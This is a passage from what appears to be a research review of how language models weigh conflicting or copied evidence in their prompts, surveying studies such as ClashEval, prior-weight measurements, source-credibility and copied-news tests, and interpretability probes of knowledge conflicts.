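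A test of judgement needs both correct and incorrect passages, or a model could get a perfect score by ignoring them all. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) includes both, with 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records. GPT-4o followed the passage 61% of the time when the passage was wrong and the model's unaided answer was right, and 90% of the time when the reverse was true. In the same two situations, Claude Opus followed the passage 31% and 90% of the time.

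Wu and colleagues altered the numbers in passages by different amounts, for example multiplying a drug dose by factors from 0.1 to 10. The models followed a passage less often when its answer was further from the truth, and when they had given their own answer a higher probability. Both tendencies are in the direction Bayes' rule requires, but the study doesn't show whether they are strong enough.

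### A law for how new evidence changes an answer

Kawada and Kellis measured how strongly a model's initial preferences carry over into its final answer. They ran over ten million trials on twelve open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters, from four families. The tasks covered eight domains, including arithmetic, logic, physics and genetics. In most trials, a user or a software tool proposed an answer and the model had to solve the original problem.

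Kawada and Kellis describe the result with a formula. Let $q(y)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ before it sees any evidence, and $p(y)$ the probability afterwards. Then

$$p(y) \propto q(y)^{w} \times b(y)$$

The exponent $w$ is the prior weight. The factor $b(y)$ is a boost for the proposed answer and equals 1 for every other answer. The symbol $\propto$ means the results must be rescaled to add up to 100%.

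Suppose a model has to calculate 4 × 28 + 15. It gives the correct answer, 127, a probability of 90%, and gives two wrong answers, 137 and 138, probabilities of 9% and 1%. A calculator then reports one of the wrong answers, which gets a boost of 4. (That is the right boost if the calculator is correct two-thirds of the time and its errors are split evenly between the two wrong answers.)

| Calculator's report | Prior weight | Final probability of 127 | Of 137 | Of 138 |
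|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 | 1 | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| 137 | 0.4 | 36% | 58% | 6% |
| 138 | 1 | 87% | 9% | 4% |
| 138 | 0.4 | 49% | 19% | 32% |

The model starts with odds of 10 to 1 for 127 over 137, and the report divides the odds by 4. With a prior weight of 1, that leaves 2.5 to 1 for 127. With a prior weight of 0.4, the starting odds first shrink to $10^{0.4}$, or about 2.5 to 1, and dividing by 4 then puts 137 ahead by 1.6 to 1.

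A Bayesian's prior weight is always 1, and the source's reliability affects only the boost. This makes the prior weight a useful measure for prompt tests, where the model usually has no record of the source and it's hard to say how much the model should trust it.

To estimate the weight, Kawada and Kellis showed a model several wrong answers to the same problem in separate trials. They measured each wrong answer's log odds relative to the correct answer, with and without the evidence. If one wrong answer's log odds are one unit higher than another's without the evidence, they should also be one unit higher with it. In the nine models that did the arithmetic task, they were only 0.20 to 0.65 units higher. Across 51 combinations of a model with another kind of task, the weight was between 0.13 and 0.69.

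A model's weight varies with the task and with whether a user or a tool proposes the answer. For Llama 3.3 70B, it was 0.64 on arithmetic but 0.17 on logic problems. On arithmetic, the weights ranged from 0.30 to 0.85 when a user proposed the answer and from 0 to 0.44 when a tool did, and every model had a lower weight for the tool. Gemma 4 E4B had a weight of 0 with the tool, which means its initial preference between the two answers had no effect on the final odds.

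A low prior weight could make the answers more accurate if the model's initial probabilities are overconfident, but the model should correct that overconfidence before any evidence arrives. Overconfidence also doesn't explain why the correction should be larger for a calculator's report than for a user's. A tool may well deserve more trust than a user, but under Bayes' rule that trust should increase the boost rather than lower the prior weight.

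In the experiments, the proposed answer received only 31–60% of the total boost, and the rest went to other answers, including the correct one. Kawada and Kellis therefore regard the formula as exact for predicting whether a model adopts the proposed answer, but approximate for the other answers' probabilities. They could measure the weight only in models whose probabilities they could access, so it remains a prediction for other models.

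### Errors the model was already prone to

The formula implies that a model is more likely to adopt a false answer if it already gave that answer some probability. In the example, the same boost raises the probability of 137 to 58% but that of 138 to only 32%. To test this, Kawada and Kellis drew 48 unaided answers to each problem and found each model's most common mistake. They then compared how often the model adopted that mistake with how often it adopted other wrong values about equally far from the correct answer.

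All nine models adopted their own common mistake more often than the comparison values. Gemma 4 31B, which was otherwise the best at rejecting wrong answers, adopted its common mistake 65% of the time and the comparison values 6% of the time. The two largest Llama models adopted theirs 99% of the time and the comparison values about 65% of the time.

A model that is more easily persuaded of an answer it already considered likely is not necessarily reasoning badly, since a Bayesian would do the same. The problem is greater when the source tends to make the same mistakes as the model. Such a source would often give the same wrong answer, so its report should raise the model's confidence in that answer less. This may happen when a model consults another model trained on similar text. Tests that use arbitrary wrong values would underestimate the harm from these shared mistakes.

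Whether a source helps also depends on how good the model is without it. On problems that the models could almost never solve, a wrong answer close to the truth raised their accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%. On a group of easier problems, the same kind of wrong answer lowered it from 76.3% to 22.4%. Let $G$ be the model's unaided accuracy, $P^+$ its accuracy after a correct proposal and $P^-$ its accuracy after a wrong one. Consulting the source helps if its reliability is higher than

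$$\bar r = \frac{G - P^-}{P^+ - P^-}$$

If we assume the model is right 98% of the time after a correct proposal, the threshold for the easier problems is 0.539/0.756, or about 71%. A source that is right 65% of the time would then make the model less accurate, although a reasoner who knew the source's reliability could always avoid this loss by ignoring the source.

Always deferring to a good source lowered accuracy less than ignoring it did. Kawada and Kellis calculated results for a source that is right 80% of the time and otherwise gives a value close to the truth. Always consulting it lowered accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points compared with consulting it only when it helped, while never consulting it lowered accuracy by 18 to 35 points.

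### Checking an answer and using it

A model could compensate for misplaced trust by checking the answers it receives. Kawada and Kellis tested this with logic puzzles in which the model must set several variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. A typical condition might be "A is true, B is false or C is true". Finding a solution can be hard, but checking a proposed one only requires going through the list.

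When a user or tool proposed a puzzle solution that broke at least one condition, all twelve models adopted it at least 93% of the time. In separate trials, the researchers asked the models whether the same faulty solutions were valid and let them write out their working. Eleven models rejected at least 90% of them, and Llama 3.1 8B rejected 73%. When asked to solve the puzzle, each model still adopted 93–100% of the solutions it had judged invalid. Qwen3 32B rejected every faulty solution in the checking trials and adopted every one in the solving trials.

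The checking scores should be read with caution because, in the tests that allowed working, the researchers asked only about faulty solutions. A model that called everything invalid would have scored 100%. When the researchers asked about single conditions, both satisfied and broken, eleven models had a balanced accuracy of 67–100%, so most of them could check at least part of a solution.

The models also did much worse when they had to judge a whole solution in one word, and ten of the twelve did no better than chance. Their ability to check a solution therefore often depended on writing out the steps, which they may not have done when solving the puzzle. If they didn't, a model that adopted a faulty solution may not have checked it. Rejecting the solution would also have meant finding another one, which was hard for some models. The weakest could solve only 2.6% of the puzzles unaided.

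Further tests in physics and molecular biology support the idea that models often don't check. The models could write up to 4,096 tokens of working before they answered, but ten of the twelve typically wrote no more than 33. Gemma 4 31B, an exception, adopted 93% of wrong proposals when it had to answer briefly, 45% when its working was relatively short and 21% when its working was longest. The problems on which it wrote more may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that longer working caused the improvement. Checking also made a measurable difference on a task where it was especially easy, comparing two strands of DNA letter by letter.

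### Facts, wording and speakers

Models are less likely to accept a false answer from the prompt when the fact is well known. In Jeripity Venkata's test, Llama 4 Maverick first gave its own answer, then switched to the false one for 85% of the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects and 54% of the most-viewed. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 95% and 72%. A Bayesian reasoner would also switch less often on well-known subjects. However, when Churina and colleagues continued pretraining on contradictory text, common facts shifted more than obscure ones. Popularity therefore seems to protect a fact against a contradictory prompt but not against contradictory training text.

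This protection doesn't appear in every model. Fouilhé and colleagues tested false statements about capital cities and found a clear effect of the country's frequency in 17 of 31 models, but almost none in Qwen3 32B, the largest. One explanation they offer is that models trained on far more text learn even the rarer capitals well. Jeripity Venkata also tested whether a prompt overrides learned facts more easily when those facts change over time, using the number of edits to a subject's entry in the Wikidata database as a measure. The number of edits had no effect after controlling for popularity. However, most of the questions were about stable facts, such as a film's director, so this doesn't contradict DynamicQA's finding about facts that do change.

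The wording of a false claim also affects whether it persuades a model. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 3,462 false claims, each worded in 19 ways. The paper counted a model as persuaded only if the model accepted the false answer and rejected the true one.

| More persuasive wordings | Less persuasive wordings |
|---|---|
| Commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France") | Weak claims ("The capital of France might be London") |
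| Formal language | Reports of someone's belief ("My brother believes...") |
| Appeals to an authority | Counterfactuals ("If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany...") |
| Language for children | |

Some of these differences are reasonable. A speaker who says "might" is less committed to the claim, and one who poses a counterfactual doesn't assert it at all. But telling someone to remember a claim, or putting it in language for a child, adds no evidence that it is true. The wording of the question can matter even more. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, one model's rate of memorised answers differed by 95 percentage points between an ordinary question and an unfinished sentence starting "Of course, the capital of". Results from a single prompt template are therefore weak evidence of how much a model relies on its memory.

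Many real prompts contain both a user's opinion and a retrieved document. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models on common-sense and mathematics questions, attributing the same kinds of statement to a user, a document or both. They estimated how much a correct statement from each source raised the odds of a correct answer. For GPT-4o on mathematics, a correct statement from a user multiplied the odds by 1.2 and one from a document by 2.6. Documents had more influence than users in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set.

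Post-training seems to create or strengthen this preference. The ratio of user influence to document influence averaged 1.19 in the Llama base models and 0.85 in the post-trained versions. In Qwen3, it fell from 0.95 to 0.84. Kawada and Kellis found a similar difference between users and tools, and showed that it can depend on wording alone. All nine models adopted a wrong answer more often when a user wrote "my calculator showed" than when the same user wrote "I believe the answer is", so anyone who can write in the prompt can make a wrong answer more persuasive by attributing it to a calculator.

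Li, Chu and colleagues call most of the models "impressionable" because they accepted both correct and incorrect statements. When a model's unaided answer was wrong, it accepted a correct statement from a user 87% of the time and from a document 90% of the time. When its unaided answer was right, it kept that answer only 41% of the time against a wrong statement from a user and 31% of the time against one from a document. The statements in these tests were wrong as often as they were right, so someone who knew this would have ignored the label "document" and usually kept their own answer. But the models had no way to detect this, because each prompt contained only one or two statements and no record of how often users or documents had been right.

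## Tests with sources of different reliability and with copied reports

A web search often returns several pages that disagree about something the model never learned, so the model has to compare the sources to answer. A Bayesian reasoner would give more weight to a report from a more reliable source and no extra weight to a copy. Researchers have used prompts that contain several reports to test whether models do both. The reports are usually about invented people and places so that the models can't answer from memory.

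### Registries, newspapers and social media users

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert showed models two tables about the same invented subject, such as a person, building or company. The tables differed in only one value. For example, one table might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. Each table had the name of an invented source above it, such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights. The researchers created 7,440 such conflicts and tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

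The model had to answer A or B, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each letter. They also asked every question without naming any sources. The difference is the source preference:

$$SP = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named})$$

Suppose a model gives the first date a probability of 55% when neither table has a source, and 80% when the first date comes from a registry and the second from a social media user. Its preference for the registry is the difference, 25 percentage points. Many models favoured a table because of its position in the prompt, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

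Every model preferred information with a named source to information marked "No source available". Across the models, government agencies ranked highest, followed by newspapers, with named people and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All the models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

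Invented sources have no track record, so the test can show which sources a model favors but not whether it favors them by the right amount. The ranking is a sensible starting guess, although follower counts are harder to justify as a guide to accuracy. Part of the agencies' lead may come from expertise rather than official status, because the researchers matched each agency to its subject. A civil registry, for example, would record dates of birth.

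Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference pointed the same way as the one in the table test and was significantly stronger. In 38, it was the reverse. A model's stated view of a source is therefore an imperfect guide to how the source will affect its answers.

### Knowing that a source is unreliable

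Ahdritz and Kleiman examined this gap in *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy). They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the style of particular websites. The reliable documents imitated the *Encyclopedia Britannica*, the *New York Times* and Wikipedia. The unreliable ones imitated sites such as the forum 4chan and a fan-fiction archive, or were rambling texts with no known author. They always instructed the model being tested to ignore untrustworthy documents and, in the question-answering tests, to say "I don't know" if it had no reliable information.

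The table gives error rates for the texts with no known author. In the second and third tests, the model also had an encyclopedia article on the same subject.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the unreliable text has an answer | 96.2% | 99.3% | 46.7% | 99.7% | 100% |
| The encyclopedia contradicts it | 32.5% | 11.2% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
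| The model writes a summary from both | 40.2% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 26.8% | 42.2% |

The first two tests make different demands. When two documents disagree, the model only has to identify the more reliable one, and the three models that reason before answering (the last three in the table) almost always chose correctly. When the unreliable text stands alone, the model has to estimate how reliable that text is in absolute terms. A Bayesian might still consider the text's figure the most likely single value, but would give it a low probability and follow the instruction to abstain. Four of the five models almost never abstained.

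A model can also identify a source as unreliable and still use it. While planning one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that a fan-fiction story was "not a factual source", but its finished summary mentioned a Climate Resilience Grant Program that appeared only in the story.

On real news articles, Gemini sometimes made the opposite mistake. Ahdritz and Kleiman paired Reuters reports with articles from unreliable sites and inserted a contradictory detail, such as the colour of someone's shirt. Gemini answered "I don't know" 22% of the time, often while saying that the Reuters article was more trustworthy. The test counts these answers as errors, though declining to answer is defensible if the better source still leaves a lot of doubt.

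All five models date from 2024 or 2025. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are also old, by giving them passages that supported the correct answers to science questions. The models reported higher confidence when a passage came from an authoritative source than when it came from an anonymous post, as Bayes' rule requires, but their accuracy didn't always improve. Irrelevant passages lowered GPT-4o's average stated confidence from 92.5% to 86.1%, though they should have had no effect.

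### Answers that leave out the conflict

When equally reliable sources disagree, neither answer deserves much more than half the probability. A useful reply would mention both, but models seldom do. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) inserted two contradictory sentences into a collection of news articles. One sentence might name John Delcroft as the original lead vocalist of an invented band, while the other named John Ashwren. They then asked 12 models for the vocalist's name.

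Each model answered 2,400 such questions with about 1,000 words of news and another 2,400 with about 25,000 words. GPT-5.2 never gave both names with the shorter text and did so 13 times with the longer one. No model gave both more than 23 times in either set. This is partly because the prompt told the model to answer with only the full name. With that instruction removed, models reported more conflicts but still missed a large majority of them. Östling and Kurfalı also ran the reasoning models at the lowest effort setting, so the results may understate what those models can do.

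The language of a sentence affected which name the models chose. The articles were translations of one another, so language was not evidence of accuracy. Most models chose the name in the Russian text less often than chance would explain, and models tended to favour the name in the text that matched the question's language.

Models also tend not to abstain when the prompt offers that choice. In one version of their test, Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered". This was the right answer when no sources were named, because the two values were equally plausible. Eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%, while Qwen2.5 32B gave it the highest, 59.4%. Naming the sources changed this probability only slightly for most models.

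Evidence that appears earlier can also carry more weight. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, estimated how much each document contributed to a model's summary. When the documents described different things with the same name, there were about three documents on average, and the first accounted for 69% of the total estimated contribution in summaries by Llama 3.1 8B. A document's position is not a reason to prefer it if all the documents are equally valid.

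The same study tested seven models on misinformation, using false evidence that matched the style of genuine evidence and sometimes cited experiments. GPT-5 did best, with 61.5% of answers correct. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 54.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.6%. Because the styles were so similar, the models had few clues to which evidence was reliable and needed outside knowledge or careful reasoning to judge it.

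### Repetition against credibility

Schuster and colleagues next tested whether repetition could overcome the models' preference for government agencies. They paired one table from an agency with a conflicting value from social media, and presented the social media value in three ways. The last column shows how much the models' average preference changed compared with a prompt that had one table from each source.

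| Social media evidence | Reports a Bayesian would count | Change in preference |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate table | Two, if independent | 33.9 points |
| Two users named above one table | Two, if independent | 6.2 points |
| The same user's table, shown twice | One | 30.0 points |

In the first case, all 13 models switched to the value from social media. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because two independent users are unlikely to give the same wrong date of birth, so their agreement could outweigh a more reliable agency. But in the second case, the models stayed with the agency, even though the same two users were present. A shared table might suggest that the users had a common source, which would justify some of the difference.

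Switching can't be defended this way in the third case, where one user's table appeared twice and added no new evidence. All the models still switched. Most also began to prefer unsourced information to information from a named source once the unsourced table appeared twice. Repetition had its largest effect when neither side had a source, so named sources still had some influence.

Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and disregard simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not by enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore fine-tuned one of their smallest models, Gemma 3 4B. They wanted it to answer a prompt with a repeated table just as the original model had answered the prompt without the repetition. The training loss was

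$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\,D(t \,\|\, s) + 0.8\,D(t \,\|\, s_{\text{rep}})$$

Here $t$ is the original model's pair of answer probabilities without repetition. The trained model's probabilities are $s$ for the same prompt and $s_{\text{rep}}$ for the prompt with a repeated table. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The first term preserves the original source preferences, and the second penalises any change that repetition causes.

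The training used newspapers and named people as sources, and the test used agencies and social media users. The training and a prompt to consider credibility together cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points, when an agency conflicted with an unsourced table. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. The effect fell by 78.3% when an agency conflicted with a social media user.

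This corrects double counting, but it may also make the model discount second reports too much. After training, the model's responses to two users with separate tables were closer to its responses to two users named above one table. If it now gives little weight to the second user in both cases, it is ignoring independent reports as well as copied ones. The test can't settle this because the prompts didn't show whether the two users had found the information separately.

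### Copied news reports

Copying is common in real news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 had near-identical text in other outlets. The true share is probably higher, because their sample held only about 28% of the collection and lacked many of the matching articles. Of the 150 matching pairs they classified, 52 were stories from a news agency, 40 came from outlets with the same owner and 22 were syndicated. Another 27 were false matches, caused by shared text such as login pages.

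To test how such copies affect a model's judgement, the researchers wrote short reports about invented people and attributed them to invented outlets. The models then judged whether a reported claim was true or false. Some claims were true in the invented world and others false, but the models couldn't have known which, and they accepted both kinds at nearly the same rates. The table shows the acceptance rates for 80 false claims.

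| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical, from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical, from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three in different words | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
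| Three in different words, with a note that they are rewrites | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

A reasoner who knew that three reports were copies would accept the claim as often as after one report. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted it far more often after three copies, and a note in the prompt that the reports shared an origin made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% of the claims after one report from an unknown outlet, so copies could hardly raise the figure.

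Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to distinguishing copies from separate reports. It accepted identical reports less often than reports in different words, which is reasonable because matching text is a sign of copying. However, the note on shared origin should have returned its acceptance rate to about 64%, the figure for one report, but the rate fell to zero for both true and false claims. Gemini Pro also accepted reworded reports less often than a single report when the reworded reports were labeled as rewrites. A false note that three copies were independent did not raise its acceptance rate, so Metales and colleagues conclude that the model treated the note on shared origin as a warning and did not use it to count sources.

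Part of this overreaction comes from having to choose between true and false. When the researchers also allowed "Unsure", Gemini Pro accepted only 11% of the claims after one report and was unsure about the rest. With the note, it was unsure about all of them. This reduced the excess discount from 64 percentage points to 11. Allowing "Unsure" also made its double counting more obvious, because three identical reports without a note raised its acceptance rate from 11% to 59%. Phi4's rate rose from 33% to 96%.

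More copies did not always increase acceptance. Ten identical reports raised Gemini Pro's acceptance rate to 85% in the true-or-false test, but Llama 3.2 accepted only 44% of the claims and phi4 50%, both lower than with three reports. Some of phi4's decline came from answers that ran past the length limit. Attributing identical reports to Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News also lowered acceptance, to 55% for phi4 and 50% for Gemini Pro. Metales and colleagues suggest that identical text from three rival organisations may have looked suspicious.

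Schuster and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 3B, with a different result. In their test, repeating one user's table led the model to favor the value in that table, while here three copies from one outlet did not lead it to accept any claim. Their task required a choice between two conflicting values and this one required a verdict on one claim, so whether a model double counts can depend on the question as well as the evidence.

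Some models discount copied reports without a note. In Kawada and Kellis's experiments, most models gave exact repetitions much less weight than the formula for a single message predicts. However, if a verbatim copy changes the answer at all, the discount is still too small.

### One report for each chain of copies

If a model ignores notes about copying, a developer can remove the copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues tested this in a simulation of continual learning, in which a model keeps training on new claims from the news. A judge model decided which claims to accept, and a small student model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, then trained on the accepted claims.

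The simulated news contained 500 true claims and 171 false ones. One, two or three independent sources reported each true claim, sometimes with copies. A single source reported each false claim, and ten other reports copied it verbatim. Software grouped the reports it identified as copies of one another into chains. The judge saw either every report so far or only the earliest report from each chain.

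| Judge | False claims accepted, all reports | False claims accepted, one per chain | True claims accepted, all reports | True claims accepted, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| phi4 | 57% | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | 85% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 69% | 67% |

Showing the judge only one report from each chain of copies lowered the share of false claims it accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points and the share of true claims by at most 4.2 points. With phi4 as judge, the share of false claims about invented people that the student learned fell from 83% to 51%. With Gemini Flash, that share hardly changed, because Gemini Flash already accepted claims from a single report.

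The number of copies mattered much less once the student trained on a claim at all. A student that trained on every report learned 86% of the false claims about invented people, and one that trained only on each claim's first report learned 83%. Both students kept training on claims from earlier in the stream, which may have reduced the difference.

The judge accepted many false claims because the simulated software recognised each copy only 92% of the time. With ten copies, the probability of missing at least one is $1 - 0.92^{10}$, or 57%, and the judge then counts the missed copy as a second source. Someone spreading a false claim can therefore gain by publishing more copies.

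Replacing the judge with a count gave worse results. A rule that accepted any claim with three reports accepted every copied falsehood and only a quarter of the true claims. A rule that required two chains instead of three reports accepted 57% of the copied falsehoods and half of the true claims.

The method failed when the copies used different words. The software compared sequences of five words and linked none of 600 articles that three language models had rewritten. The judge therefore saw every reworded copy, and phi4 accepted 67% of the false claims with or without the filter.

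Metales and colleagues then compared content instead of wording. A rewritten article usually keeps the original's names, dates and figures, while an independent report adds new ones. Their second test flags a report as a copy if more than 60% of its names, numbers and quotations also appear in an earlier report. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. When they instructed phi4 to add invented details, the test caught 74% of the rewrites.

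The researchers inserted the claims into 15,084 real articles and ran both tests together on them. The arrows show the change from all reports to one per chain.

| Claims accepted | phi4 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| False, with verbatim copies | 57% → 9% | 56% → 7% |
| False, with reworded copies | 67% → 14% | 62% → 9% |
| False, with reworded copies and invented details | 67% → 34% | 62% → 25% |
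| False, from two colluding sources | 62% → 61% | 30% → 30% |
| True | 51% → 49% | 34% → 24% |

The result for verbatim copies is partly circular, because the researchers had used the same software to find those copies. The results for rewrites don't have this problem, but they rely on only 20 sets of each kind, all written by one model. The judges also read only the inserted claim, not the whole article.

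The ten-point drop in the true claims Llama 3.2 accepted is only partly a drawback. Many true claims had only one original source, and Llama 3.2 had accepted some of these because of copies. A Bayesian would have given them the same probability with or without the copies, so the model had accepted them for a bad reason. A developer who wants the model to learn true news would still notice their absence.

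The method fails when two sources agree on a lie and write their own reports, because there are no copies to remove. Detecting such collusion requires other information, such as who owns the outlets. The method also misses many rewrites of agency stories and press releases. Journalists often add names and figures of their own to these, and the content test recognised only 17% of 63 such pairs.

### Two papers from one clinical trial

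Many medical research reports are neither copies of one another nor independent. After publishing the main results of a clinical trial, researchers may release a longer follow-up or an analysis of one group of patients. Each paper can add information, but they all draw on the same patients, so if chance or a design flaw distorted the trial, every paper may contain the same error.

*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models take this into account. In one case, the claim was that the drug erenumab reduces the frequency of migraines. The model first saw the main report of a trial called STRIVE, then either a later analysis of STRIVE or a report of a separate trial, ARISE.

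In one task, the researchers showed GPT-5.5 both additional reports, one from an independent study and one a later paper from the original trial, and asked which was independent. It answered correctly ten times out of ten in each of three medical cases. But when it had to assess the claim using the original evidence and only one additional report, it wrongly marked the later paper from the same trial as independent corroboration five times out of five in every case. It almost certainly wasn't reacting to repetition alone, because it recognised exact repeats and prompts with no new evidence in all 45 tests across nine cases.

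The two tasks were separate conversations, so the model could not see its correct answer from the first task during the second. It identified the shared trial when the question required it, but did not apply the distinction when combining the evidence. Unlike Gemini 2.5 Pro with the note on copying, GPT-5.5 gave dependence too little weight.

In two further medical cases, GPT-5.5 wrongly marked the second report from the same trial as independent four times out of five. When instructed to combine evidence by trial, it never made this mistake, and it still counted reports from separate trials as corroboration. The same instruction didn't help Qwen3 4B or Gemma 3 4B, which made the mistake every time. In one case, Qwen made it even when told explicitly that the two reports came from the same trial.

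This evidence is narrow. Only five of the study's 14 medical cases test shared origin on its own, and repeating a question five times doesn't add independent cases. The four models other than GPT-5.5 have 4 to 8 billion parameters, and many of their outputs broke the required format, so Krishna and colleagues could not score them. The main measure is a yes-or-no label for whether a follow-up is independent, which may not match how much weight the model gives that follow-up in its conclusion.

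### Comparing models with the exact answer

Shao and colleagues measured the weight directly, using their exact benchmark for correlated reports. In each problem, two sources give three reports each about a hidden yes-or-no fact. The prompt states the initial probability, each report's reliability (always 65%), the correlation, and which reports share a source.

Two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were within 0.1 percentage points of the exact Bayesian answer on 2,974 and 2,975 of 2,976 problems, respectively. Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, did worse. Luna underused the reports, often repeating the initial probability. Haiku gave too much weight to agreeing reports from one source at every level of correlation.

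The researchers also tested an instruction to count only the earliest report from each source. The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports counted as, and Haiku's error, measured as the average squared distance from the exact probability.

| Correlation | Correct weight | Haiku's weight | Haiku's error, no instruction | Haiku's error, with instruction | Error of a model that follows the instruction exactly |
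|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 | 0.0139 | 0.0434 | 0.0441 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 | 0.0185 | 0.0251 | 0.0230 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 | 0.0221 | 0.0126 | 0.0123 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 | 0.0312 | 0.0010 | 0 |

The instruction improves Haiku's answers when the reports are nearly copies and makes them worse when the reports are nearly independent. Suppose yes and no are initially equally likely and all six reports say yes. If the reports are independent, the exact probability of yes is 97.6%, but counting one report per source discounts too much and gives 77.5%. If each source's reports are copies, 77.5% is correct, but the weight in the table implies that Haiku would ignore the dependence and answer about 97%.

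Opus and Sol followed the strict instruction against double counting almost perfectly, which made their answers worse at every correlation below 1 because they had been right without it. How closely a model follows such a rule is therefore a poor measure of how well it weighs evidence. A milder note, saying that copies add nothing but different reports from one source may add something, barely worsened any of the four models' answers. However, it corrected Haiku less than the strict instruction did when the reports were copies.

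Two older open-weight models heavily double counted dependent reports. Three fully dependent reports should have had the weight of one, but Qwen2.5 32B gave them a weight of 3.4 and Gemma 3 27B a weight of 5.5, both more than three independent reports should have. Their prompt told them not to show any working, which may have contributed. When Shao and colleagues restricted Haiku in a similar way on 998 problems, the number of answers within 0.1 points of the exact one fell from 375 to 75, though they ran this test at a different time.

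The success of Opus and Sol shows that recent models can account for dependence between sources in a calculation. But the prompt had supplied each source's reliability and the correlation between sources, and estimating these is the hardest part of the problem for a reader of real news. In an exploratory test, the researchers described the correlation only in words. Opus then matched the answer based on the full information in 319 of 998 problems, and Sol did so in 435. With the exact numbers, both matched it in all 998. Some loss was unavoidable because the words conveyed less information than the numbers. Both models still gave less weight to agreeing reports when the description indicated stronger dependence.

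## Where the conflict is settled inside the network

Most of the tests so far judged a model by its output, which can't by itself show whether the model weighed two sources or gave the answer it could recall more easily. With open-weight models, researchers can look for the difference by reading and changing the numbers the network computes as it produces an answer.

### Layers, heads and two tools

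A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, its internal state, and every layer adds something to that list. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, write the update as

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the state at token $i$ after layer $\ell$. The term $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from the layer's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and $m_i^{\ell}$ comes from its feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time and can supply stored associations. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 25 heads each. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the last token into a probability for every possible next token.

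The logit lens converts the model's internal state after a middle layer into word predictions, as the model normally does after the last layer, to get a provisional answer. Activation patching tests whether part of the internal state has a causal effect on the answer. The researcher runs the model twice, copies that part from the first run into the second, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the second run now gives the first run's answer, the copied part can change the outcome.

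### Two universities for one man

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou applied both tools to contradictions within the training text. They invented biographies of 2,000 people and gave 1,000 of them a second biography that contradicted the first about a university or an employer. Niels Cavalli, for example, attended the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. They then trained each of four small models twice, once on all 3,000 biographies (the mixed version) and once on only the first biography of each person (the clean version).

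The mixed models learned both answers. GPT-2 XL gave the first answer an average probability of 43% and the second 41%, and the other three models were just as evenly split. This is close to frequency matching, since each answer appeared in one biography. The wording of the prompt often changed which answer was more probable. For 49–69% of the people, depending on the model, each answer was the more probable one under at least one of five wordings.

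The logit lens showed that the mixed and clean versions of GPT-2 XL became more certain at the same pace until layer 40. After that, the clean model's certainty kept rising, while the mixed model's fell as probability moved to the competing answer. In the other models, the two versions also diverged near the final layer. Pham and colleagues suggest that a model settles on an answer early and that the contradiction affects it only in the final layers. However, the lens detects only information that already has the form of a next token, and it is less reliable in early layers. Earlier layers could represent both universities in a form the lens can't decode.

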